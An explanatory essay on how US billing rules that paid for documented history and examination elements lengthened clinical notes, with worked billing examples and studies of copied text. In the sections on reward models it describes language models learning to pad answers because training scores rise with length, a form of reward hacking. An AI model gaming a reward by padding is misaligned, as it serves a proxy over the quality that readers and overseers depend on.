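# Note bloat and billing incentives: how paying for documented elements lengthened clinical notes, and what this suggests for AI training rewards

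## Clinical notes, billing levels and proxies

A clinical note is the text a clinician writes to record a visit or a day of hospital care. In the United States these notes have grown longer, and much of the added text repeats earlier notes or does little to help treat the patient. Clinicians call this note bloat. *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade* (Rule, Bedrick and colleagues, 2021) reports that the median office note at one Oregon medical center was 60 percent longer in 2018 than in 2009.

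Many doctors blame billing for long clinical notes. From the 1990s until reforms in 2021 and 2023, the price of a visit depended partly on how many items of history and examination the note included. Something that looks similar happens in AI training, where models learn to write longer answers when the score used to train them tends to rise with length.

The note below is an invented example of the kind of text clinicians complain about.

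> **Reason for visit:** Follow-up of blood pressure and diabetes.
>
> **History:** 64-year-old with hypertension, type 2 diabetes, high cholesterol and arthritis of the right knee, here for follow-up. Takes medications as prescribed. Checks glucose at home. Was doing well at last visit. L calf sore since Tues after flight. Walks most days. Never smoked. Father had heart disease.
>
> **Review of systems:** General: no fever, no weight loss. Eyes: no change in vision. Ears, nose, throat: negative. Heart: no chest pain. Lungs: no cough. Digestive: no nausea. Urinary: negative. Musculoskeletal: no new pain. Skin: no rash. Neurological: no headache. Psychiatric: negative.
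>
> **Examination:** Well-appearing. Heart regular, no murmur. Lungs clear. Abdomen soft. Extremities: no swelling or tenderness. Skin normal. Alert and oriented.
>
> **Results:** Sodium 139, potassium 4.2, chloride 102, bicarbonate 25, urea nitrogen 16, creatinine 0.9, calcium 9.4, A1c 7.1.
>
> **Plan:** Hypertension, stable, continue current medication. Diabetes, stable, continue current medication. Return in three months.

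The new information in the note is seven words in the history about a sore calf after a flight. This can mean a blood clot in a leg vein, which a doctor would want to check promptly. A colleague who opens the note two days later has to find those words and then decide whether to believe them, since the standard wording further down records no new pain and no tenderness. The plan repeats the one from the last visit word for word and does not mention the leg.

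### Who uses a note

For most clinicians, a note's most important reader is the next clinician, who may be the same doctor three months later and mostly wants to know what has changed. Rule and colleagues report that medical associations have argued that a note exists mainly to support care by summarizing the patient's condition, the team's actions and the author's thinking.

Patients read notes too. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 required that they have free access to their electronic health information. In *How to Teach Good EHR Documentation and Deflate Bloated Chart Notes*, Frayha (2025) worries that long notes full of jargon will confuse them.

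Other readers of the note never meet the patient. A billing specialist may review it before the practice sends its claim to the insurer. If the insurer is Medicare, the federal program that mainly covers people over 65, an auditor may also read it later. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS) runs Medicare and pays claims through private contractors. According to CMS's *Evaluation and Management Services* (2026), a contractor can ask for the note to confirm where the visit took place, whether the patient needed the service and whether the claim reports it correctly. Other contractors look for overpayments to recover, or for fraud.

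A malpractice lawyer may read the same note years later to look for what the doctor failed to do. Medical students learn to prepare for that reader through the saying "If it wasn't documented, it wasn't done." *It’s time to change our documentation philosophy*, a paper on neurology notes, lists the resulting habit of recording negative findings as one cause of long notes.

These readers want different things, so no single length is right for all of them. A line recording a normal skin examination is clutter to the next doctor but may be what the auditor is looking for. *Practice Efficiency in Dermatology* repeats the advice that every component of a note should serve billing, legal protection or continuity of care. That rule would still allow most of the invented note, provided somebody could use it to support a bill.

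### From a visit to a payment

The visits discussed here are evaluation and management (E/M) visits, in which the clinician assesses and manages a patient instead of performing a procedure. After the visit, the clinician or a billing specialist picks a code from a catalogue that the American Medical Association (AMA) maintains. The code depends on the setting, whether the patient is new to the practice, and the billing level, which is a grade for how demanding the visit was. The highest level for office visits is 5, which pays the most.

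Each code carries a weight in "relative value units". KFF's *What to Know About How Medicare Pays Physicians*, from a health policy research group, lists the three parts of the weight: the clinician's work, the expenses of the practice, and liability insurance. Medicare adjusts each part for local costs, adds them up and multiplies by a dollar amount, the conversion factor:

payment = (work + practice expense + liability insurance) × conversion factor

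The AMA's *Medicare physician payment schedule* gives a 2027 factor of $32.63 per unit for most physicians, unless Congress acts. If one billing level is weighted one unit higher than the level below it, choosing the higher level brings in $32.63 more. Medicare usually pays 80 percent of the fee and the patient owes the rest, according to MedPAC's *Physician and other health professional payment system* (2021), so the patient would owe about $6.53 of the difference. These sums are small for one visit, but a practice bills such visits all day. Private insurers and some state programs often base their own rates on Medicare's schedule, according to *Fixing Medicare Physician Payments* by CRFB, a budget watchdog, so the relative prices of the levels also matter well outside Medicare.

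Word count appears nowhere in this arithmetic. Two visits with the same code, in the same place, earn the same money whether the note runs to half a page or six. Under the old rules, though, the level depended partly on documented elements, meaning items of history and examination that counted once the clinician had written them down. (The remaining criterion was medical decision-making: the problems addressed, the data reviewed and the risk of the treatment decisions.)

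In the claims manual that applied under those rules, CMS (2020) made medical necessity the overriding test and wrote that the volume of documentation "should not be the primary influence" on the level billed. Contractors passed this on to physicians, as in Palmetto GBA's *E/M Weekly Tip* (2020). But the same section of the manual required a comprehensive history for a level 5 visit with a new patient, which meant a review of all the body systems and a complete past, family and social history. A doctor who left some of this out could not bill level 5, however hard the case was, unless counseling or coordinating care had filled more than half the visit, in which case time set the level. So although Medicare did not reward volume itself, it rewarded completeness, which required longer notes.

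CGS Administrators' *E/M Coding*, a notice from one of the contractors, describes a resulting tendency to "over document" and then bill a higher level than the patient's condition justified. The contractor's reviewers were not supposed to count text with no bearing on the patient's situation that day. It is less clear how reliably contractors could spot such text. *CMS and Its Contractors Have Adopted Few Program Integrity Practices* (2014), from the Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services, reports a survey of 18 contractors. Fifteen said they could identify overdocumentation in electronic records and only nine said they could identify copied text, but nobody checked their answers.

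### Electronic records, templates and copy-forward

An electronic health record (EHR) is the software in which clinicians write and store notes, results and orders. Congress began subsidizing EHRs on a large scale in 2009. Ten years later, nine in ten hospitals and more than 80 percent of office-based physicians had one, according to *Unintended Consequences of Nationwide Electronic Health Record Adoption* (Colicchio, Cimino and Del Fiol, 2019).

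Most of the invented note could come from two features of this software, templates and copy-forward. A template is a prepared layout that inserts standard wording or data from the record, which here produced the review of systems, the examination and the row of blood results. Copy-forward reuses text from an earlier note, which here produced the plan. Colicchio and colleagues say that clinicians often start from the patient's previous note. The HHS Office of Inspector General noted that in some systems, one click on a checkbox generates extensive text, which may be inaccurate if the clinician does not edit it properly.

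On paper, doctors had to write every additional element by hand at every visit. With a template, somebody writes the wording once and it then appears in thousands of notes without further writing. This makes it hard to tell how much billing and software each lengthened notes, because the payment rule gave doctors a reason to record more and the software removed most of the work of doing so. Clinicians also copy text for a reason that has little to do with billing levels. Those in *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record* spoke of pressure to see more patients, and one trainee regarded copying as the only way to function.

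### Proxies, fraud and ordinary adaptation

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what one wants. Medicare wanted to pay for the work a visit took but could not watch the visit, so it used the elements documented in the record as a proxy for that work. This proxy may be quite good before payment depends on it, since a doctor who examines more will usually write more.

The trouble starts with the payment. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Proxy gaming means raising the proxy without raising what it stands for. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of the same problem in AI, write the gap as

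Δ = r* − r̃

where r* is the true objective and r̃ is the proxy. Gaming pushes r̃ up while r* stays put or falls. Some theorists reserve the term "reward hacking" for cases in which r* actually falls. The difference matters for notes, because extra text is not harmful in itself, as Rule and colleagues point out. It does harm when it gets in the way of something a reader needs to do.

Gaming in this sense need not be deliberate or fraudulent. In a case at the fraud end, the Department of Justice announced in March 2019 that CareWell, a chain of urgent care centers in New England, would pay $2 million to settle allegations of inflated claims. According to HealthLeaders, prosecutors alleged that the company had ordered clinicians to examine and document at least 13 body systems in the history and at least nine in the physical examination, even when the patient's complaint did not call for it.

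*Electronic Health Record Workflows in Acute Care Surgery*, an ethnographic study, describes a surgeon who built the standard templates for a department's progress notes. The surgeon tried to meet every financial and legal requirement, including a separate skin examination that seemed clinically pointless but would not otherwise have counted. The record is accurate if the doctor using the template examines the skin, but if a tired resident skips that step and leaves the default wording in place, the record is false, even though no one set out to cheat. Another surgeon in the study complained of having to add details to operative notes because the hospital's coders were convinced that the rules required them, though the surgeon was fairly sure they did not. People adapt to the rule as they understand it, or as the person sending the reminders understands it, and this can make notes longer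 than the payer requires.

Most of what follows concerns this ordinary kind of adaptation. The inspector general uses "overdocumentation" for both false and irrelevant text, which suits an investigator but blurs the distinction between them.

### How a reward trains a language model

A language model is a program that generates text one piece at a time, using probabilities learned from a very large body of writing. To make its answers more useful, developers train it further on a reward, which is a numerical grade for each answer. People cannot grade millions of answers by hand, so a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, uses a second model to grade them.

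It starts with comparisons. People see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers then train a reward model to predict those choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the usual formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give 50 percent, and a lead of one point gives 73 percent. In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from its starting point. The score is a proxy, like the count of documented elements, and Wang and colleagues expect the same pattern. They expect high scores to go with real quality early in training, and strong optimization to then find answers whose scores don't match their quality.

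Length bias is a scorer's tendency to rate longer answers higher at equal quality. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) models it by splitting the score into a quality part and a length part. If two answers are equally good and the longer one gains a point from length alone, the reward model will predict that people prefer it 73 percent of the time. The bias comes partly from human choices. Longer answers are over-represented among the preferred ones in the data that reward models learn from, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes, and the correlation between score and length has lasted from the first such systems to the present. However, *One Bias After Another* (2026) found that some leading reward models overcorrect and mark long answers down.

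Some questions need a long answer, just as some patients need a long note, so preferring a longer answer is not always a bias. *One Bias After Another* therefore tests reward models on school mathematics problems, where an answer can be padded or compressed and stay correct. By its standard, a reward model should not score a wrong answer above a right one because of verbosity alone. Clinical notes can't be tested as cleanly, because nobody has an answer key for what a note should have contained.

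### The question

The billing rules paid for documented elements, not length. The claim being tested is that notes grew longer as a by-product, because clinicians and their software recorded more of these elements. This is true only if recording more elements raised the billing level often enough to be worth doing, the elements account for much of the added text, and clinicians or template designers added them because of the payment.

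Notes also grew for reasons other than billing. In *Addressing Note Bloat*, Genes, Sills and colleagues (2025) attribute the problem in emergency medicine to a combination of billing, fear of malpractice suits and the convenience of EHR tools. A change in the billing rules is also an imperfect test of whether billing was the cause. If notes had shrunk as soon as the counting of documented elements stopped, that would be strong evidence that it was. If they stay long, billing may never have mattered much, or clinicians may still be using the templates it produced.

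The comparison with AI is also imperfect, because a reward model reads the answer itself, so length can directly affect the score. In billing, length could affect payment only through the documented elements. A closer match is a rubric reward, a training reward computed by checking an answer against a list of criteria, because it also gives credit for items, and length increases as a side effect. Billing and reward models also differ in what their proxies are meant to track. A reward model's score is meant to track the quality of the answer, and padding lowers that quality. Medicare's count was meant to track the work of the visit, not whether the next doctor could find the sore calf in the note.

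## What the 1995 and 1997 billing rules counted

Medicare had billing levels for about three years before it had rules for documenting them. In 1992 it moved to its current fee schedule, and the AMA wrote new visit codes to go with it. Moore (2010), in *Documenting History in Compliance With Medicare's Guidelines*, explains that the Medicare agency, now called CMS, put off the documentation rules because introducing a new payment system for every physician in the country was already enough work. Doctors were then unsure what a note had to contain to justify each code, and the contractors who reviewed claims wanted a standard to judge them by. The agency published guidelines in 1995 and a revised version in 1997. After widespread complaints about its complexity, the revision took effect as an alternative to the 1995 version, not a replacement.

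In CPT Assistant's *Documentation Guidelines for Evaluation and Management Services Questions and Answers* (1995), the agency and the AMA told physicians that they did not have to use the guidelines. But Medicare's contractors would use them to check claims after payment, so ignoring them was risky. In *Documentation Guidelines for E&M Services* (2005), CMS told contractors to keep reviewing with both versions and apply whichever favored the physician. Most other insurers tended to follow Medicare, according to Moore.

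Together, the guidelines and the code definitions worked like a scoring function that took in a note and returned a billing level. History, examination and medical decision-making were each graded on a four-step scale. For patients already known to the practice, the four steps corresponded to levels 2 to 5. Level 1 was for minimal visits and required none of the three elements. For new patients, a history or examination below the top grade counted for one level less. Levels given below are for known patients unless stated otherwise. A further rule combined the three grades.

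### History

A history had to state the chief complaint, the reason for the visit. CMS's *1995 Documentation Guidelines for Evaluation and Management Services* divide the rest of the history into the history of the present illness, the review of systems, and the past, family and social history.

The history of the present illness describes the current problem. Eight kinds of detail count towards it: location, quality, severity, duration, timing, context, modifying factors (what makes it better or worse) and associated symptoms. One to three of these make a brief history, and four or more make an extended one. Moore shows how small the step from brief to extended is with the example of a patient who has an intense, throbbing pain in the neck. That description has three elements (severity, quality and location), and adding "since yesterday" supplies the fourth.

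The seven words about the sore calf in the invented note also contain four elements: location, quality, duration and context. That is enough for the top grade for this part of the history. Four details about a stuffy nose would have earned the same grade, because the guidelines gave no extra credit for important details.

This list worked badly for patients with several well-controlled diseases. Moore asks how a doctor can record the duration of a symptom the patient doesn't have. CMS's *1997 Documentation Guidelines for Evaluation and Management Services* therefore let doctors count the status of three chronic conditions instead. From September 2013, CMS also allowed this in notes that otherwise followed the 1995 version.

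The review of systems is an inventory of symptoms, organized by body system. The guidelines list 14 systems. Level 3 required only the system related to the complaint, level 4 required at least two, and level 5 required ten. For the past, family and social history, level 4 required one item, such as smoking status. Level 5 required an item from two of the three areas for a patient already known to the practice, and from all three for a new patient.

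The weakest part set the grade:

history = min(present illness, review of systems, past/family/social)

So a history that was otherwise complete but covered only nine body systems counted as level 4. Recording a tenth system raised the level, even if that system was the skin and the patient had come about a cough.

The guidelines allowed some shortcuts. After recording the relevant findings, the doctor could cover the remaining systems with a phrase such as "all others negative." The doctor did not need to recopy a review of systems from an earlier visit if the new note gave its date and location and any changes. Patients could also fill in these parts on a form. By January 2020, according to CMS's *Evaluation and Management Services Guide* (2020), doctors seeing known patients in the office could focus on what had changed and did not have to re-record the required list if the note showed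 that they had reviewed it.

Under these rules, a complete review of systems could fit on one line, which weakens the claim that Medicare forced doctors to write long histories. Doctors still had reason to write the longer version, because ten separate entries are easier to defend in an audit than a blanket phrase, and a template produces them just as quickly.

### Examination

The two versions differed most in how they graded the physical examination. The 1995 guidelines recognized 12 organ systems but set a number only for the top grade, which required findings on at least eight of them (or a complete examination of a single system). Level 3 and level 4 examinations differed only in that one was "limited" and the other "extended," and doctors and reviewers had to decide for themselves where to draw the line.

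The 1997 guidelines replaced this judgment with lists of bulleted items. The list for ears, nose, mouth and throat had six, including assessing hearing and inspecting the lips, teeth and gums. A level 3 examination required six items from anywhere in the full list. Level 4 required 12 items from two or more areas, or two items from each of six areas. Level 5 required the doctor to perform every listed item in at least nine areas and document at least two from each, for a total of at least 18. Separate lists covered specialist examinations, such as those of the eye or the skin.

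In both versions, a doctor could write just "normal" or "negative" for a part of the body unrelated to the complaint, but had to describe any abnormal finding rather than just write "abnormal". That makes clinical sense, but it also made normal findings in unrelated parts of the body the easiest elements to add.

### Medical decision-making

Medical decision-making was graded on how many diagnoses or treatment options the doctor had to consider, how much data there was to review, and how risky the situation was. Two of the three had to reach a given grade, so the overall grade was the middle of the three.

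The guidelines define most of medical decision-making without numbers. They describe the diagnoses for levels 3, 4 and 5 as "limited," "multiple" and "extensive," and use similar terms for the data. For risk they give a table of examples, on the grounds that risk is "not readily quantifiable." One stable chronic illness is low risk, and two are moderate risk. Rest is a minimal-risk treatment, and managing a prescription drug is moderate risk. The highest-risk entry in any column sets the overall risk.

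A doctor could therefore check a history by counting but had to argue for the complexity of a decision. The trade-press article *HCFA's E/M Documentation Guidelines* reports that, according to federal auditors, well-intentioned physicians often coded identical services as much as two levels apart. The auditors blamed differing interpretations of all three components, including the ones that could be counted.

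### Two of the three components

For a new patient, all three components had to reach the level billed. For an established patient, meaning one whom the doctor or a colleague of the same specialty in the practice had seen within three years, two were enough. AAPC, an organization for professional medical coders, advised readers to disregard the lowest of the three. In symbols, with H, E and D for the highest levels that the history, the examination and the decision-making would each support:

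new patient: level = min(H, E, D)

established patient: level = median(H, E, D)

The table lists the thresholds for office visits by established patients. The payments are the national Medicare amounts for 2020 from CMS, before local adjustments.

| | Level 3 (code 99213) | Level 4 (99214) | Level 5 (99215) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present illness | 1–3 elements | 4 elements, or status of 3 chronic conditions | Same as level 4 |
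| Review of systems | 1 system | 2–9 systems | 10 systems |
| Past, family, social history | None | 1 item | 1 item from each of 2 areas |
| Examination, 1995 version | Limited, affected area and related systems | Extended, affected area and related systems | 8 organ systems, or one complete system |
| Examination, 1997 version | 6 items | 12 items in 2 or more areas, or 2 in each of 6 | All items in 9 areas, with 2 from each documented |
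| Decision-making | Low complexity | Moderate | High |
| Medicare payment, 2020 | $76.15 | $110.43 | $148.33 |

Doctors learned the requirements as numbers. *99213 vs. 99214* (2018), in the family physicians' journal FPM, offers "4, 2, 1" as a memory aid for the level 4 history: four elements of the present illness, two body systems, and one item of past, family or social history.

Because the billing level was the median of the three grades, a doctor whose decision-making was graded lowest could raise the level by documenting more of both the history and the examination. When decision-making was graded highest, the doctor still needed either the history or the examination to match it. A physician who had made a difficult decision about a very sick patient therefore could not bill level 5 unless the note also contained a ten-system review or a full examination, or counseling had filled most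 of the visit. The rule rewarded extra text in honest notes on hard cases as well as in notes that inflated easy ones.

Some organizations read the rule more strictly. The American Academy of Ophthalmology's *Established Patient 99213 Documentation Requirements* (2020) states that decision-making must be one of the two components. Under that reading, the history and examination can't raise the billing level above what the difficulty of the case supports. But the Medicare manual required only "at least 2 out of 3 criteria," and the 1995 and 1997 guidelines add no such condition.

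### One cold, two notes

Suppose an established patient comes in with a cough and the doctor diagnoses a cold. The note could read:

> Dry cough for three days. Lungs clear. Common cold. Rest and fluids.

These 12 words contain two elements of the present illness (quality and duration) and one examination finding. The history is at level 2 because there is no review of systems, and the examination is also at level 2. Decision-making is at level 2 as well, because a cold is a minor problem, rest is a minimal-risk treatment and there are no data to review. The median of the three levels is 2, and Medicare's 2020 payment for a level 2 visit was $46.19.

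Now suppose the doctor asks more questions, examines more of the patient and records all of it:

> **History:** Mild dry cough for three days, worse at night. Never smoked. No family history of asthma.
>
> **Review of systems:** General: no fever. Eyes: no redness. Ears, nose, throat: no sore throat. Heart: no chest pain. Lungs: no shortness of breath. Digestive: no nausea. Urinary: no burning. Musculoskeletal: no joint pain. Skin: no rash. Neurological: no headache.
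>
> **Examination:** Well-appearing. Eyes clear. Throat normal. Heart regular, no murmur. Lungs clear. Abdomen soft, not tender. Skin: no rash. Gait normal.
>
> **Assessment and plan:** Common cold. Rest and fluids.

The note now documents four elements of the present illness (severity, quality, duration and timing), a review of ten systems, and one item each of social and family history, which makes it a level 5 history. The examination has findings on eight organ systems, which is level 5 under the 1995 guidelines. Decision-making is still level 2 because the patient has the same cold and gets the same advice. The visit's level is the median of 5, 5 and 2, which is 5, and a level 5 visit paid $148.33.

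The longer note has 86 words and 24 elements, while the shorter one has 12 words and three elements. Based on the element count alone, the longer note earns $102.14 more. In a hospital-owned clinic, where Medicare pays the physician less per visit, the difference would have been $87.33, based on rates from the American Society of Echocardiography (2021).

The longer note has exactly as many elements as level 5 requires. Without "Urinary: no burning," the review of systems covers only nine systems, the history drops to level 4 and the payment falls by $37.90. An eleventh system would not raise the payment. The doctor could also have replaced most of the list with "all other systems negative" and been paid the same, because payment depended on the elements documented rather than the 86 words.

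The choice of guidelines matters too. Under the 1997 version the same examination contains eight bulleted items, which is only level 3. The median of 5, 3 and 2 is 3, and the visit pays $76.15. Since contractors had instructions to use whichever version favored the doctor, the 1995 result would stand, at least as far as counting went. (Under the rules that replaced these in 2021, the two notes would score the same unless the doctor billed by time.)

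### The medical-necessity requirement

CMS did not intend to pay the level 5 rate for treating a cold. By law, Medicare pays only for reasonable and necessary services. According to CMS's claims manual, billing a higher level was not appropriate "when a lower level of service is warranted." The manual's warning about the volume of documentation still allowed volume some influence on the level billed, but under the 2020 guide, doctors should not use volume to choose a level at all.

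The code definitions support the same conclusion. Palmetto GBA's *Established Patient Office Visit* describes level 4 problems as moderate to high in severity, and a cold is less severe than that. A strict reviewer could pay for level 2 on that basis alone.

A more lenient reviewer might follow CGS Administrators and disregard only the information that had no bearing on the patient that day. In the longer note, that removes the urinary symptoms, the joints, the skin and the gait, among other things. It leaves four elements of the present illness, a few relevant systems and the smoking history, which are still enough for a level 4 history. Reviewers could class the remaining examination of the throat and lungs as either "limited" or "extended", so even without the irrelevant text, the visit comes out at level 3 or level 4 and pays $29.96 or $64.24 more than the short note.

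The requirement also limited what Medicare paid but not what doctors wrote. If a doctor documented enough for level 5 and billed level 2, the extra text brought no penalty and might help if anyone questioned the claim. Writing too little could cost money. AAPC describes a review in which the contractor National Government Services lowered the level of hospital visits because the notes didn't meet its documentation requirements. The contractor also complained that some providers had billed by the amount of documentation. Both complaints are fair, but a doctor could respond to the first by adding text and to the second by billing a lower level, without deleting anything. CMS's 2020 guide opens its list of principles with a version of the medical students' saying about undocumented care.

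### A small model

The incentive can be written down in a line. Let e be the number of documented elements, P(e) the payment and c the cost to the writer of adding one element. A writer who cares only about income chooses e to maximize

P(e) − c·e

P is a step function that rises at each threshold. The 1997 guidelines give the exact thresholds for a cold, where decision-making stays at level 2. The table shows the fewest elements needed to reach each level.

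| Level | Elements needed | Payment, 2020 | Extra pay per extra element |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | $46.19 | n/a |
| 3 | 8 | $76.15 | $4.28 |
| 4 | 19 | $110.43 | $3.12 |
| 5 | 34 | $148.33 | $2.53 |

If an element costs the writer more than $4.28, the most profitable note has one element. At $3.50 it has eight, at $3 it has 19, and below $2.53 it has 34. These figures ignore medical necessity and honesty, and they understate the work for level 5, where the doctor has to examine more than the note needs to show. The model shows the direction of the payment incentive, but whether clinicians followed it is a question for the evidence on billing and note growth.

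The effort c includes both doing something and writing it down. A template removes nearly all of the writing, but an honest doctor still has to look at the patient's eyes before leaving "Eyes clear" in the note. For someone who leaves the default wording in place without looking, c falls to about zero.

As c approaches zero, the best choice becomes 34 elements for every cold. At zero, 34 elements and 60 pay the same, so the writer has no reason to stop at the threshold. If a template inserts 60 elements by default, removing one takes a click or two and risks dropping below a threshold by mistake, so leaving it in is easier and safer. As a rough test, notes should stop just past a threshold when each element takes effort to add, and run well beyond it when elements take none.

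Each element also takes up readers' time, which the writer doesn't count. Call this burden h per element, so a note with e elements places a burden of h·e on its readers. A few elements, such as the absence of fever, are worth reading, so h really applies to the rest. The payment only moves money from Medicare and the patient to the doctor, but the readers' time is lost. The writer therefore gains from including any element that brings in more than c, even though the people involved, taken together, gain only if its clinical value exceeds c + h.

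Once c is close to zero, nothing in P(e) − c·e limits the length of a note, because P never falls as e rises and the writer doesn't bear h. Even if reviewers applied medical necessity perfectly, it would only make P flat above the level the case warranted.

Making the writer pay for readers' time might not help much either, because the steps in the payment are so large. Suppose three people read the note, each spends two seconds on every element, and their time is worth $3 a minute. Then h is 30 cents, and the 33 unnecessary elements in a level 5 note about a cold waste about $10 of their time. A writer who could add elements for free but had to pay that $10 would still take the extra $102. The charge would have to exceed $2.53 per element before the writer gave up even the top level.

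### Holmström and Milgrom, and Kerr

Economists and management scholars had described this kind of problem before the guidelines existed. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom consider a worker who divides effort between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. In a simple version with two tasks, the worker chooses efforts t₁ and t₂ to maximize

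α₁t₁ + α₂t₂ − C(t₁ + t₂)

where α₁ and α₂ are the rates of pay for each task and C is the cost of total effort. If the employer can't measure the second task, α₂ is zero, and paying more for the first draws effort away from the second. Holmström and Milgrom conclude that the employer may do better with a fixed wage, even if it can measure the first task perfectly, as long as the worker is willing to put some effort into both without being paid by results.

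For notes, the measured task is recording elements and the unmeasured one is making the note clear to the next doctor. The fixed wage would be a flat fee per visit. In 2018, CMS's *Calendar Year (CY) 2019 Medicare Physician Fee Schedule (PFS) Proposed Rule* proposed something close to this, a single rate of about $93 for levels 2 to 5 of an established-patient visit. CMS later settled on separate rates. A flat fee pays the same for a patient with a cold as for one with heart failure, so it gives doctors a reason to avoid the sicker patient.

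The multitask model fits paper notes better than electronic ones. On paper, writing out a normal skin examination left the doctor less time to write a clear summary. With a template, the measured task takes almost no effort, so it no longer displaces much other work. The harm then comes mainly from the clutter (h·e in the small model) and from nobody paying the doctor to trim it.

Steven Kerr's *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975) includes the example of universities that hope for good teaching but reward research. Kerr thought such mismatches arise partly because organizations are fascinated with objective criteria and so reward whatever they can count. The billing guidelines fit this description fairly well, since they set exact thresholds for history but describe decision-making mostly with adjectives.

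Medicare counted documented elements to check how much work a visit had taken, so it is less obvious that it also wanted readable notes. The 1995 guidelines do list "communication and continuity of care among physicians" before accurate payment among the purposes of a medical record. They call for a record that is "complete and legible," but set no standard for how easily the next physician can find information in it.

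## Measurements of note length and copied text

Clinicians had complained about note bloat for years before anyone measured its growth on a large scale with a published method. Epic Systems, a large EHR company, had estimated that its clients' notes doubled in length between 2009 and 2018, but did not explain how it reached that figure.

Rule and colleagues analyzed 2.7 million office notes by 6,228 authors in 46 specialties at Oregon Health & Science University. The median note grew from 401 words in 2009 to 642 in 2018, or about 5.4 percent a year. Notes grew by about half in primary care and by 84 percent in adult specialties. The university had used the same EHR since 2006, so a switch from paper can't explain the growth.

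Median redundancy, defined here as the share of a note's words repeated from the same author's last note on that patient, also rose, from 47.9 percent to 58.8 percent. Multiplying median note length by median redundancy gives a rough estimate of how many words were repeated. A typical note had about 192 repeated words and 209 new ones in 2009, and about 378 repeated and 264 new in 2018. On this estimate, repetition accounts for about three quarters of the added words. The rest were not in the previous note, but they include new blood results that the software imported as well as anything the doctor wrote.

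### Two ways of counting repeated text

Rule and colleagues used sequence alignment to measure repeated text. Their program lined up each new note with the last note the same author wrote about the patient, keeping the words in order and leaving gaps where the two differed. Each word in the new note that matched the earlier note counted as repeated. This part of the analysis excluded notes if the patient's last visit in that specialty was with someone else or there was no earlier visit, which left 1.05 million notes, or 39 percent of the total.

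Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, looked for repeated ten-word sequences instead. Their program moves a ten-word window through the note, one word at a time. It counts all ten words as duplicated if the same sequence appears earlier in the note or in any earlier note on the patient, whoever wrote it.

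An invented example shows how far apart the two methods can be.

> **The same doctor's last note:** Blood pressure well controlled on lisinopril 10 mg every morning. Quit smoking ten years ago.
>
> **A cardiologist's note from last month:** Echocardiogram in March showed normal pumping function and no significant valve disease.
>
> **The new note:** Blood pressure well controlled on lisinopril 20 mg every morning. Echocardiogram in March showed normal pumping function and no significant valve disease. Former smoker who stopped about a decade back.

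| Sentence in the new note | Words | Repeated, by alignment | Repeated, by ten-word matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Echocardiogram | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Smoking | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole note | 30 | 9 (30%) | 12 (40%) |

The doctor changed one word of the blood pressure sentence. Alignment still matches the other nine words, but there is no longer a matching run of ten. The echocardiogram sentence comes from a colleague's note, so alignment with the doctor's own last note finds no matches for it. The smoking sentence rewords earlier text, and neither method counts any of it. A reader of both earlier notes would learn only the new dose, one word out of 30.

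Alignment also depends on the order of the text. If a doctor moves the medication list from the top of the note to the bottom, the program can match the list or the text it moved past, but not both. Zhang, Pakhomov and colleagues therefore tested several measures against human judgment in *Evaluating Measures of Redundancy in Clinical Texts*. For 250 pairs of sentences, two physicians rated how much of the information in one sentence also appeared in the other. Their ratings correlated with each other at 0.87. Plain alignment correlated with their average rating at 0.76, and the best alternative at 0.83. That alternative compared windows of four words after removing common words and treating different forms of a word as equal. Plain alignment is therefore a reasonable measure for single sentences, though the test did not cover whole notes.

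Estimates of copied text depend heavily on how long a match must be to count. *Detecting clinically relevant new information in clinical notes across specialties and settings* (Zhang, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier study of veterans' records that required 40 identical words in a row and found copied text in 9 percent of progress notes. Another early study aligned hospital notes and classed 54 percent of the text in progress notes as redundant. The two studies used different matching rules, and they also measured different things, since the first figure is a share of notes and the second is a share of text.

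### The Penn records

Steinkamp and colleagues studied 104 million notes of every kind, written from 2015 to 2020 about nearly two million adult patients at Penn Medicine in Philadelphia. They included notes by nurses, therapists and front-desk staff. Of the 33 billion words, 50.1 percent were duplicates. They traced 54.1 percent of the duplicated text to the note's own author and the rest to other people.

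The difference between Penn's 50.1 percent and Oregon's 58.8 percent doesn't establish that Oregon's doctors repeated themselves more. The studies used different matching methods and included different notes. Penn's figure includes each patient's first note, which counts as almost entirely new, while Rule and colleagues excluded such notes. Penn's figure also covers telephone messages and other short notes that rarely repeat anything.

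The two figures are also calculated differently. Oregon's is the median across notes, while Penn's is a share of all words, so long notes affect it more. Suppose a record contains one 1,000-word note that is 70 percent duplicated and nine 50-word phone messages with no duplication. The median note is 0 percent duplicated, but 48 percent of the words are duplicates. The difference matters at Penn because note lengths there were skewed, with a median of 62 words and a mean of about 316.

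The Penn figure falls to about 27 percent of all words when restricted to text from the same author, which is closer to what Rule and colleagues measured. This is probably too low, because the program attributes duplicated text to the most recent note that contains it. If a colleague copies a doctor's paragraph and the doctor then copies it again, the program counts the colleague as the source. Two doctors who use the same template also appear to be copying from each other.

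### How much of Penn's rise is an artifact

The share of duplicated text at Penn rose from 33.0 percent in notes written in 2015 to 54.2 percent in those written in 2020. At least part of this rise is probably an artifact, because the collection begins on January 1, 2015, and Steinkamp and colleagues describe no search of older notes. A paragraph that a doctor copied in February 2015 from a note written the previous November would count as new. By 2020 the program had five years of earlier notes to search.

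A rough calculation shows that this artifact could explain most or even all of the rise for outpatient notes. Suppose the true share was 54.2 percent every year. To measure only 33.0 percent in 2015, the program would have to miss 39 percent of that year's duplicated text because its only source was older than the collection. For a patient who comes every three months, one of the four visits in 2015 is the first in the collection, so the program would miss about a quarter of the duplicated text. For a patient who comes every six months, it would miss half.

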